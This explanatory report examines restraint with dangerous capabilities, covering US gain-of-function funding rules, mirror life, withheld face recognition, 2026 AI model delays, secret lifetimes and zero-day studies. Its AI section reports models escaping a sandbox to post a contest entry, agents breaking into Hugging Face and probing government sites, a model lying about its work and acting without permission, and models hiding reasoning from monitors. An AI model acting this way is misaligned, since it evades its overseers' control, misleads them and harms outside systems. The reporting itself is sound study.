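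A scientist who applies for a federal life sciences grant must first state in writing whether the project is, or might become, dangerous gain-of-function research. If so, the scientist and an institutional committee of at least five members make an initial assessment of risks and benefits. If an agency then wants to fund the project, the scientist and committee prepare a full assessment and a plan to prevent any prohibited outcome. Both documents go to a new government-wide board, which is supposed to respond within 90 days, or 30 days in urgent cases.

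Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, wrote in the Wall Street Journal that funding agencies would no longer grade their own homework. That is largely true when the board reviews a project. Its members will include specialists in law enforcement and biosafety as well as biologists, and the government must publish their names. But the funding agencies set up the board, and it only makes recommendations to them. If everyone involved thinks a project raises no concern, the agency still decides by itself.

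Audits are meant to catch scientists who wrongly answer "no". The board "may" check up to 25 per cent of negative attestations at random each year, but it has no required minimum, so a false statement would have at most a one in four chance of selection and possibly none. Checking even a much smaller share would be a lot of work, because NIH alone has typically made around ten thousand new research grants a year. A quarter of those would mean some 2,500 audits, in addition to the board's reviews.

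The penalties are severe enough to compensate for some of this. An institution can lose its current federal funding and be barred from new life sciences funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the institution. Compliance is also a condition of payment, so institutions that don't comply can be sued under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

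These penalties can also apply to people who have not lied. A scientist whose experiment unexpectedly produces a prohibited result must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours, and failing to recognise the result can bring the same five-year ban. Universities may well respond by discouraging any research close to what is on the list.

The policy barely covers results that already exist. It suggests that journals consider stricter review of manuscripts on borderline research, a weaker version of the pre-publication review that physicists accepted in 1940.

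### Private money and computers

The ban applies to federal funding. An institution that receives any federal life sciences money must report its privately funded gain-of-function work to the government once a year, but the policy does not forbid that work. It only encourages companies and institutes that take no federal money to follow similar procedures, and warns that those that don't might later be refused grants or contracts. The White House acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research would require new legislation.

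Purely computational research is also allowed unless it involves a foreign country or institution of concern. A scientist may design a new biological agent with software, and the rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the government chose to monitor AI in biology rather than prohibit funding for it. There is a good argument for drawing the line there, since a design on a computer cannot infect anyone and the same programs help develop vaccines. But anyone can copy a design, including people the policy does not cover.

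Turning a design into a real agent will probably require synthetic DNA. In November 2026 the White House issued a separate policy under the same order, which requires scientists with federal life sciences money to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen every order of 50 or more units of the genetic code. It takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* praises the policy's verification and penalties but points out that it too does not apply to private buyers.

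### Supporters and critics

Supporters of the 2026 policy argue that no benefit could justify some experiments, and that the old rules were a confusing patchwork. A health department page, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (ASPR, 2026), describes the policy as "a single, clear standard" that will restore public trust. Allen Segal of ASM, the American microbiologists' society, told CIDRAP that the policy was a step towards holding the rest of the world to American standards (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Within the United States, however, he would rather fund safer facilities and training than prohibit research.

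Few people outside the government find the policy clear. Lipsitch cautiously supported Trump's order in 2025, but after reading the policy he said the ways of implementing it "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, 2026). Gronvall thinks it is meant "to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease. She also objects that scientists often cannot predict the outcome of an experiment, which is why they run it.

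Gronvall's claim about the government's intentions is hard to establish, since the policy explicitly allows work on vaccines and treatments. Her prediction is more plausible, because a scientist choosing between two projects now has a reason to avoid the one that might need a 90-day review and could lose the university its funding. Nobody can count the proposals that researchers decide not to write, but the tuberculosis suspensions have given them reason to be cautious.

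Agencies could also use their implementation rules to fix much of the vagueness Lipsitch complains about. The policy gives two deadlines for these rules, 120 days in one place and 180 in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period, which ended in the second half of November. The rules had not appeared by late September, when CITI Program's *Understanding the New USG Policy for High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) offered researchers a webinar on what to expect. It is unclear whether the agencies met the November deadline. A delay would not be surprising, since the DNA screening policy came out 15 months late. It would matter to the scientists whose projects NIH suspended in 2025, because the agency will not process those projects until the rules and the review board are in place.

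### Mirror life

Scientists raised the alarm about mirror life before anyone could do the dangerous work, whereas the flu controversy began after two groups had finished their experiments. Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands, and living things use almost entirely one form of each. Natural proteins, for example, consist of "left-handed" building blocks. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed.

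Chemists can already make some mirror molecules, but nobody can make a mirror cell. The molecules are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that a mirror cell might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and that the viruses and other organisms that keep natural bacteria in check might not be able to attack it. They thought building one was at least ten years away and recommended that nobody try unless new evidence showed it would be safe. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up.

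This resembles Bostrom's suggestion that a society invest less in discovering certain things. It doesn't meet the definition of restraint given at the start, because nobody has the capability yet. Stopping this early means giving up much less than stopping later. No laboratory has a finished result to publish, few careers depend on the goal, and chemists can continue to study the useful molecules. However, the evidence of danger is theoretical, and some scientists consider a ban premature. Describing a possible weapon also drew attention to it, though this was less risky than publishing a recipe for a transmissible virus because the weapon is still far from being built.

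Under the 2026 policy, creating a mirror organism is a prohibited outcome, so federal agencies cannot fund it. No government had banned the work by law when *Science* reported on the policy, according to 虎嗅网, and an American company could still try to make one with private money.

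## What have technology companies and AI labs held back?

Technology companies have sometimes built a product, decided that it could do too much harm, and kept it from their customers. Google and Facebook did this with tools that could identify a stranger from a photo. In 2019 OpenAI held back a model that wrote text for nine months. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both held back much more powerful models, usually for weeks, but often kept using them themselves.

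### Face recognition

In 2011 Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, told a conference that the company had built a face recognition tool and withheld it because people could use it "in a very bad way". He said it was the only technology he knew of that Google had built and then decided to stop. Facebook had a similar tool. *The Technology Facebook and Google Didn't Dare Release* (2023), by the New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill, describes a demonstration at Facebook's headquarters in early 2017. An engineer wore a baseball cap with a smartphone fixed to the brim. When he turned towards a colleague, the phone said the man's name aloud after about two seconds.

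Facebook and Google held back a way to identify anybody in the street, but neither company gave up face recognition altogether or held back the science. Facebook suggested names for the friends in its users' photos for about a decade, and closed that feature only in 2021. Facebook researchers published a method in 2014 that was nearly as accurate as a person, and Google researchers published a better one the next year.

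A small company could therefore build what the large ones had withheld. Hill reported in January 2020 that Clearview AI, a little-known New York start-up, had derived its algorithm from academic papers and copied more than three billion photographs from Facebook and other websites. The company said more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using its app in the previous year. An officer could upload a picture of a stranger and see other pictures of the same person, with links to the pages they came from.

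It isn't clear how much Google and Facebook gave up by holding back. Plenty of people would have liked such a tool, but an Illinois law lets residents sue companies that collect their face data without consent, and Facebook agreed to pay $650 million in a case about photo tagging alone. Both companies had billions of users and a lot to lose from a scandal, whereas Clearview had no other business to protect. Google and Facebook's restraint kept the tool out of products that half the world used, but other companies could still sell one.

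### GPT-2 and the charge of publicity

GPT-2 was a language model, a program that predicts the next word of a text and can therefore write. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, it published a paper and a small version of the model but kept the full version. It worried that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Over the following months it released larger versions one at a time. In November it released the full model and said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. (Other researchers had published their own copy by then.)

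Many AI researchers saw OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 as a publicity stunt. OpenAI had shown the model to journalists in advance, and newspapers reported that it was too dangerous to release. Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading hype and fear while making its work harder to reproduce. Shevlane interviewed 42 members of the AI research community about this and two later attempts to limit sharing, and found that such attempts met resistance in a field used to sharing its models.

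OpenAI got far more attention than a language model normally attracted, but it also called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong, which advertisers rarely do. A better objection is that OpenAI gave up very little by waiting. In February 2019 it was still a nonprofit with no product to sell, so the delay mainly annoyed other researchers.

### Six decisions in 2026

By 2026 both labs had paying customers waiting for the next model, so a delay could cost them significant revenue. In each of the following cases, the company itself made the decision.

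| What the company held back | Stated reason | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: general access to Claude Mythos | Its skill at finding security flaws | 7 April to 9 June | Filters on risky requests |
| OpenAI: its own staff's access to a long-running model | The model got around restrictions | Not stated, but over by early July | New monitoring and further training |
| OpenAI: training of its latest models | A break-in by its agents, and the hacking ability of a coming model | Two weeks, or until 28 August for the largest run | Tighter security and monitoring |
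| OpenAI: release of GPT-6 Astra | Its hacking ability | 7 August to 3 September | Safeguards that OpenAI judged sufficient |
| OpenAI: training, for a second time | Agents' unexpected behaviour on government websites | From about 25 September | OpenAI's condition was additional safeguards |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception, and acting without permission | Permanently | OpenAI moved on to later models |

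### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

*Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the public first heard of Claude Mythos through a data leak in March 2026. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but judged it too good at finding weaknesses in software for general release. Instead, it gave access to vetted organizations, including Apple (MacRumors, 2026), through a scheme called Project Glasswing. Nature's *Too dangerous to release* explains that Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start, because a tool that helps a company find its own security flaws will also help criminals find them. Some people reportedly got unauthorized access.

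Nine weeks later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which vetted users received that day, but different safeguards. When somebody asks Fable 5 for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology or chemistry, the system passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. It does the same with some requests that could help a rival train a copy. Anthropic said that at least 95 per cent of early sessions involved no such handoff. Mythos 5 has fewer of these limits, and only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers can use it.

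Anthropic had said in April that wider access would depend on building good enough safeguards. Dianne Penn, one of its heads of product, told Nolan that the company released the model because it had grown more confident in those safeguards. Her explanation is consistent with the April statement, but Anthropic itself decided when the safeguards were good enough, and it had reasons to hurry. It had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public just over a week earlier, and it charged twice as much for Fable 5 as for Opus 4.8. However, Penn also said the company had set the filters conservatively, knowing that they would block some harmless requests and irritate customers.

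### The model OpenAI took away from its own staff

In the spring of 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerned how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI had designed the model to work for very long periods on its own. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes what happened when employees used the model.

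Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. In one test it entered a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to report its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to post entries on a public website. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the closed-off computing environment meant to contain it, and posted its entry. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by an Anthropic model. OpenAI could not take the finding back, just as the *Physical Review* could not recall the letter from Berkeley in 1940.

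After several such incidents, OpenAI stopped internal use of the model. Its engineers turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks. They also added a monitor that reviews the model's whole sequence of actions, because steps that look harmless individually can be harmful together. When they replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the misbehaviour still missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

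Of the 2026 cases, this one comes closest to storing a weapon without using it, because OpenAI itself stopped using the model for a time. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon called the model a "well loved system" and said that taking it down had slowed the company's internal work. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes this in his newsletter, thezvi, praised the pause but objected to how it ended. He thought OpenAI had become better at catching the model's attempts to break out without removing whatever caused them. OpenAI reported some improvement in the model's behaviour and no serious evasion in the weeks since access resumed, but the company was still relying heavily on the monitor.

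Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI kept the post about the safety problem off its official social media account because it worried that people would take it for self-promotion. OpenAI had faced similar suspicions of hype over GPT-2 seven years earlier.

### The pauses after the Hugging Face break-in

By the end of that week the public also knew of a worse incident, in which agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, during a cybersecurity test in July. OpenAI stopped research work in which its most advanced models could run code or reach the internet, then fairly quickly allowed a restricted version of that work to resume. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI disclosed this pause on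 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

The pause covered only part of OpenAI's work. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and tests continued. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, after the new security requirements were in place.

OpenAI had a second reason for caution. On 7 August it disclosed that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, a coming model that had played no part in the break-in, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability. Under its safety rules, a model is at that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human help. The rules require stronger safeguards for such a model, so OpenAI slowed Astra's development and release. A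 White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

Further tests confirmed that Astra was at the critical level. OpenAI began releasing it anyway on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning, because it considered the new safeguards sufficient. It limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after forbidden targets 56 per cent of the time when running without its usual safeguards. Astra never did so, although OpenAI designed and ran the tests itself.

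OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered, but doing nothing also carried risks. The security researcher Joshua Saxe, quoted in thezvi, described the pause as a company "pursuing its self interest", since nobody wants to train models that keep breaking out and exposing their maker to lawsuits. OpenAI also risked losing more staff. Its head of safety systems and several other senior people had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought more researchers would have followed without a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

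Saxe is probably right that OpenAI acted out of self-interest. That doesn't disqualify the case if OpenAI gave up something it could have had, just as fear of Allied bombers doesn't disqualify the German army's. OpenAI gave up time in a close race. Anthropic had said four days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, and in February it had dropped a promise to stop training if its models advanced beyond its ability to control them.

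On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly over the summer while searching federal government websites. Hours later it halted training again, pausing work on its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the agents did not appear to have exposed any private information. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to need more pauses in future.

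### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Three days later OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff (2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*) that it had become worse in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it would press ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

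OpenAI's researchers had raised these concerns during internal testing. The company decided to work on the safety of later versions, which it expected to be even more capable, rather than fix and release this one. MacRumors reported that ChatGPT subscribers were getting a newer model, GPT-6.2 Sol, by late November.

OpenAI gave up a product that was days or weeks from launch, which was a larger sacrifice than a four-week delay. The decision was also partly ordinary quality control. Customers don't want an assistant that lies about its work, so OpenAI might have lost business by selling one. It would be harder to hold back a model that customers loved and that was dangerous mainly to other people. Mythos was closer to that, and Anthropic found a way to sell it within nine weeks.

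### Employees who doubt that the models can be released

The headline of Mills's 24 November article called the labs' internal models "too powerful to ever release". Many employees doubted that these models could be sold safely, but some of them thought the problem could be fixed.

The employees' doubts are about control. Much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests. More capable models find more ways to pass by cheating, including getting around safety rules. Researchers used to catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models now sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. One researcher expected that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", which would make good results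 on a safety test harder to trust.

Some employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models, and that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us." As an example, the spokesperson said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

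Anonymous accounts are hard to weigh, and "many" could mean almost any number of people. Critics have long suspected that such warnings are a sales pitch. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, report the charge that both companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would protect them from competitors. The three reporters answer that dozens of insiders have sounded more and more frightened over months of conversations. The charge fits executives' speeches better than it fits the November report, since employees who privately accuse their bosses of putting profit first do little to help them. The companies' public statements also support part of the account. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August that its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that they did not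 reliably do what their developers intended.

### Withheld from the public and at work inside

Some of Mills's sources favoured keeping the most powerful models inside the companies. The labs were already doing this to a considerable extent, and in some cases they released a model's proofs but not the model itself. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. An unreleased OpenAI model produced proofs for hundreds of other problems. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra had helped to solve long-standing problems in mathematics before customers could use it.

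The models also did routine work that outsiders never saw. In August Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model called Model 2, which seemed to be more powerful than Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's report that staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, autonomous tasks, and generating data. The fact that a model is unreleased is not by itself evidence of restraint. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, but it did not say the model was too dangerous. It said that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never means to sell.

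A model withheld from the public can still do harm. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI distinguishes the danger that people might misuse the model from the danger that the model might take harmful actions nobody asked for. Withholding the model prevents most misuse, though insiders could still misuse it and others could steal it. It does nothing about the second danger while the lab keeps running the model, and OpenAI acknowledges that this danger applies to internal development as well as to release.

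The Hugging Face break-in is the clearest example. MacRumors reported that two of OpenAI's models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that the company had not released. They were undergoing safety testing, so the harm occurred during the process meant to establish whether a model was safe to release, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) points out. Anthropic's models also gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models in its own cybersecurity tests, most of them by Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserves for vetted users, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

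The break-in also fits Kwon and Casper's observation about weaker safeguards on internal models. Before August, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover every training run and experiment in which a model could use tools. OpenAI tested the safeguards that its public products had in July and concluded that they would have prevented the break-in.

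## How long do such secrets last?

Most of the secrets in these cases lasted only a few years once other people were working on the same problem. A secret can end when an insider leaks it, somebody steals it, or an outsider discovers the same thing. Good security makes leaks and theft less likely but cannot prevent independent rediscovery.

### Lead times

The lead time is how long the first holder had a capability before somebody else matched it.

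| Capability | First held | Matched | Lead | How the lead ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years | Soviet research, helped by spies |
| Idea of public-key encryption | GCHQ, 1970 | Stanford, 1976 | 6 years | Independent rediscovery |
| Cocks's method | GCHQ, November 1973 | MIT, 1977 | Under 4 years | Independent rediscovery |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, about 1974 | Academics, 1990 | About 16 years | Independent rediscovery |
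| General ability of a leading closed AI model | Anthropic, September 2026 | Moonshot, November 2026 | 64 days | A rival published comparable weights |
| Hacking ability of the best closed AI models | Early 2026 | Z.ai, later in 2026 | 6 to 7 months | A rival published comparable weights |

The first Soviet bomb closely copied the American plutonium design. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, had passed the design to Soviet intelligence, and he was not the only spy there. By common estimates, espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. It could not have saved much more, because Soviet engineers still had to find uranium and build reactors.

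Outsiders matched the cryptographers' work without espionage. The MIT group found a practical method of public-key encryption within a year after Diffie and Hellman described the idea in print, whereas GCHQ had needed more than three years after Ellis's report. Publishing the problem was apparently enough to get it solved. Differential cryptanalysis probably stayed secret longer because few outsiders in the 1970s were studying the kind of cipher it is used against.

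AI leads are much shorter. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so the lag between these models and closed ones shows roughly how soon an ability becomes available to everybody. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well to the release of each major open-weight model. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

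The lag is longer for hacking, which is the ability that labs cited for several of their delays in 2026. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found in October that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored where the best closed models had stood six or seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute had measured four to seven months for two earlier open-weight models, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

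These figures depend a good deal on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of eight to ten months on private tests but only four to six on public ones. Developers may do better on tests they can prepare for.

The lags also start from the day a closed model reached the public. If a lab first used its model privately for six months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, its lead was six months longer than the lag. A model that the lab never released might stay ahead even longer, because competitors could not train their own models on its answers.

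### Two studies of secret software flaws

A list of lead times is biased towards secrets that ended, since a secret that nobody else has found can't appear in it. Software flaws offer better statistics because there are thousands of them and some samples include flaws that are still secret. A "zero-day" is a flaw with no publicly released fix. Someone who knows of one can write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to attack a computer.

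The RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examined 207 exploits that a private group had collected since 2002 and checked which of the underlying flaws had become public. Many had not, so averaging only the lifetimes that had ended would have given too low a figure. Ablon and Bogart therefore used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. For the 127 exploits with suitable records, they estimated an average life of 6.9 years. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. No type of flaw clearly lasted longer than the others.

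Ablon and Bogart also found that a median of 5.76 per cent of a stockpile would become public in a year if its owner regularly threw out the flaws that others had exposed. The figure was less than 1 per cent over 90 days and about 40 per cent over the whole 14 years.

In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris started instead from flaws reported to software makers. They collected 2,679 records, nearly all of serious flaws, from the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Overall, at least two separate parties had reported 12.7 per cent of the flaws. The rate was 10.8 per cent for Chrome and 21.9 per cent for Android. OpenSSL's rate was only 3.5 per cent, but its records were poor. For example, two teams found its Heartbleed flaw within days of each other in 2014, and OpenSSL credited only one.

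An earlier version of the paper gave higher rates for both browsers, partly because Google's testing software had filed some of the duplicate reports automatically. That version also suggested that up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year might be flaws the US government had kept secret and others had rediscovered. Herr and colleagues dropped this estimate in the revision because nobody outside the government knows what kinds of flaws it holds.

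### Why the two estimates differ

The studies measured different things. People who report flaws to companies often look in the same programs for the same rewards, and may use the same automatic tools, which would help explain why they find the same flaws. The private group in the RAND study wanted flaws it could exploit or sell. Ablon and Bogart suggest that such groups look for different flaws and use different methods, such as reading code rather than testing it automatically.

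Both methods also miss some rediscovery. Once a company has published a fix, people have little reason to report the flaw again, so Herr and colleagues mostly saw duplicates from before the fix. Ablon and Bogart counted a flaw as found only when it became public. As Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out, this count leaves out adversaries who find a flaw and keep it secret, the people a government worries about most.

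The estimates are closer than they look. To calculate the average life, Ablon and Bogart assumed a constant risk of discovery. An average life of 6.9 years then implies that 1 − e^(−1/6.9), or about 13.5 per cent, of the surviving flaws become public each year. That is more than twice their stockpile figure and close to the rate Herr and colleagues found. Much of the difference between Ablon and Bogart's two figures arises because the stockpile calculation includes exploits that stopped working when somebody rewrote the software, and others whose status was uncertain, while the life expectancy calculation excludes both.

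A yearly rate of 5 to 15 per cent therefore seems reasonable for valuable flaws in that period. The rate has probably risen since, because AI models can now search for flaws too. The private group took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, and AI models now make that work cheaper. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that had appeared in Firefox's public code but had not yet reached users.

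### EternalBlue

Rediscovery rates don't account for theft, which ended the best-known secret of this kind. That secret was EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for a flaw in how Windows computers share files. Former officials told the Washington Post that the agency had used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw, though it had discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to report.

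In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers, whose members have never been publicly identified, began publishing stolen NSA tools. The NSA warned Microsoft about the Windows flaw that one of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May somebody used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment. WannaCry disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. In June, NotPetya used the same exploit to spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and did an estimated $10 billion of damage. The American government later blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya.

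A software flaw can remain dangerous after it stops being secret. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organizations still had not installed it when WannaCry struck.

Using a secret can also give it away. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group had used tools related to the NSA's since March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group might have copied them after observing an NSA attack.

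### Deciding which flaws to disclose

The American government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to report flaws. In November 2017, six months after WannaCry, the White House published the rules. An agency that finds a previously unknown flaw submits it to a board that includes the intelligence agencies and departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security. The board weighs how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how useful the flaw is for spying and how likely others are to find it. If members cannot agree, they vote. The board reconsiders every year the flaws it keeps secret, but agreements with foreign partners or private sellers can exempt a flaw from the process.

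How often others rediscover a flaw matters a great deal in deciding whether to disclose it. Lawfare argues that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, even a board acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose. Herr and colleagues thought the higher rates they found should lead the government to reconsider its standards. Neither study could examine the flaws the government itself was keeping secret. The theft gives a small hint about those, since somebody else had already found one of the five serious flaws in the Shadow Brokers' release, but Herr and colleagues warn against relying on so small a sample.

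The government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, according to the first official count to become public. Ten of them had been through the process before. The count did not include the number of flaws the government kept.

RAND estimated that keeping at least five cyber weapons working for one American military programme would cost between $125 million and $375 million over five years. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how long the flaws these weapons exploit will last.

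### How the number of holders matters

A simple model shows why secrets become harder to keep as more people or organizations hold them. Suppose that each of n holders has a chance q of losing or revealing the secret in any year, independently of the others. The chance that the secret survives t years is then

(1 − q)ⁿᵗ

If q is 5 per cent, a secret with one holder has a half-life of 13.5 years, meaning it has an even chance of lasting that long. With five holders, the half-life is 2.7 years.

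How long a secret lasts depends on how many people know enough to give it away. More than 30,000 people worked for Biopreparat, but foreign governments did not learn its scale for about 16 years. If every employee had known the secret, it would have had an even chance of lasting that long only if each employee's chance of revealing it was below about 1 in 700,000 per year. Compartmentation kept the number of people who knew it far smaller.

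In practice the holders' risks are not independent. If five companies store a secret with the same contractor, one break-in could expose all five copies. If the holders always failed together, five would be no worse than one, and the half-life would return to 13.5 years. For a given q, the formula therefore overstates the risk of adding holders when their risks are shared, although sharing a weak contractor may well raise q.

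The risks in different years aren't independent either. Suppose nobody knows whether q is 1 or 9 per cent, and each is equally likely. The average is still 5 per cent, but the chance that one holder keeps the secret for 20 years is 48 per cent, compared with 36 per cent if q is exactly 5 per cent. A secret that has lasted a long time is probably one of the safer ones. However, q can rise, for example when researchers get better tools.

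The formula also leaves out the chance that outsiders will make the same discovery. If that chance is 10 per cent a year, which is between the two rates from the RAND data, the half-life falls to 4.4 years for one holder and 1.9 for five. Even if no holder ever failed, it would be only 6.6 years.

### The unilateralist's curse

Some holders reveal a secret because they believe that publication will do more good than harm. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They imagined a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Any of them can take an action that affects everyone, but each may misjudge whether it is a good idea. If they all follow their own judgment, the action happens as soon as one of them favours it, so the most optimistic person decides for everyone.

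Suppose that publishing a finding would be harmful, and that each person who could publish it has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking otherwise. With five such people, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent, and with twenty it is 88 per cent. The risk rises as the group grows, even if everyone is equally careful. Bidders at an auction face a similar problem, since the winner is often the one who most overestimated the object's value.

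Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest three remedies:

1. The members of the group can share their evidence and reasons before anyone acts. The American board that reviews software flaws does this. But discussion may spread the secret further, and people may still disagree at the end of it.
2. Each person can correct for the curse privately. Somebody who wants to publish when everyone else has refrained should treat the others' restraint as evidence and demand a stronger case than usual.
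3. Each person can defer to the group, for example by accepting a majority vote or the decision of a body with authority over the question.

All three depend on people wanting the same thing, and competitors often don't. Joliot's group in 1939 may have judged the danger differently from Szilard, but it also had a discovery to claim and research to fund. Clearview sold the kind of face search Google and Facebook had withheld, and had little reason to defer to them. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Chinese labs were improving their open-weight models' hacking skills while some American labs slowed their releases. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 beat both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of finding known flaws. Z.ai had so far given access only to selected security partners, though, which suggests it saw some of the same danger.

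Deferring to the group can also be a mistake. The two pathologists who hid tissue samples after the Sverdlovsk outbreak acted against the wishes of nearly everyone with authority over them, and their evidence helped expose the Soviet programme. People in large institutions are often already too reluctant to speak up, and a general rule of deference would make this worse.

The unilateralist's curse can also work in reverse. If any single member of a review board can block publication, the most pessimistic member decides, and the board will suppress some findings that would have done more good than harm.

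## Which explanations of restraint fit the cases?

No single explanation covers both the nerve gas that Germany left in storage and the face search tool that Google never released. Fear of retaliation best explains the first, while the pause in virus research had more to do with control over funding or permission. The technology companies' restraint is harder to explain, because what they did for the public's sake also tended to protect their business.

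### Five explanations

1. **Low value:** the capability was worth little to its holder.
2. **Retaliation:** the holder feared that an enemy would answer in kind.
3. **Norm:** people whose opinion mattered to the holder thought that use was wrong.
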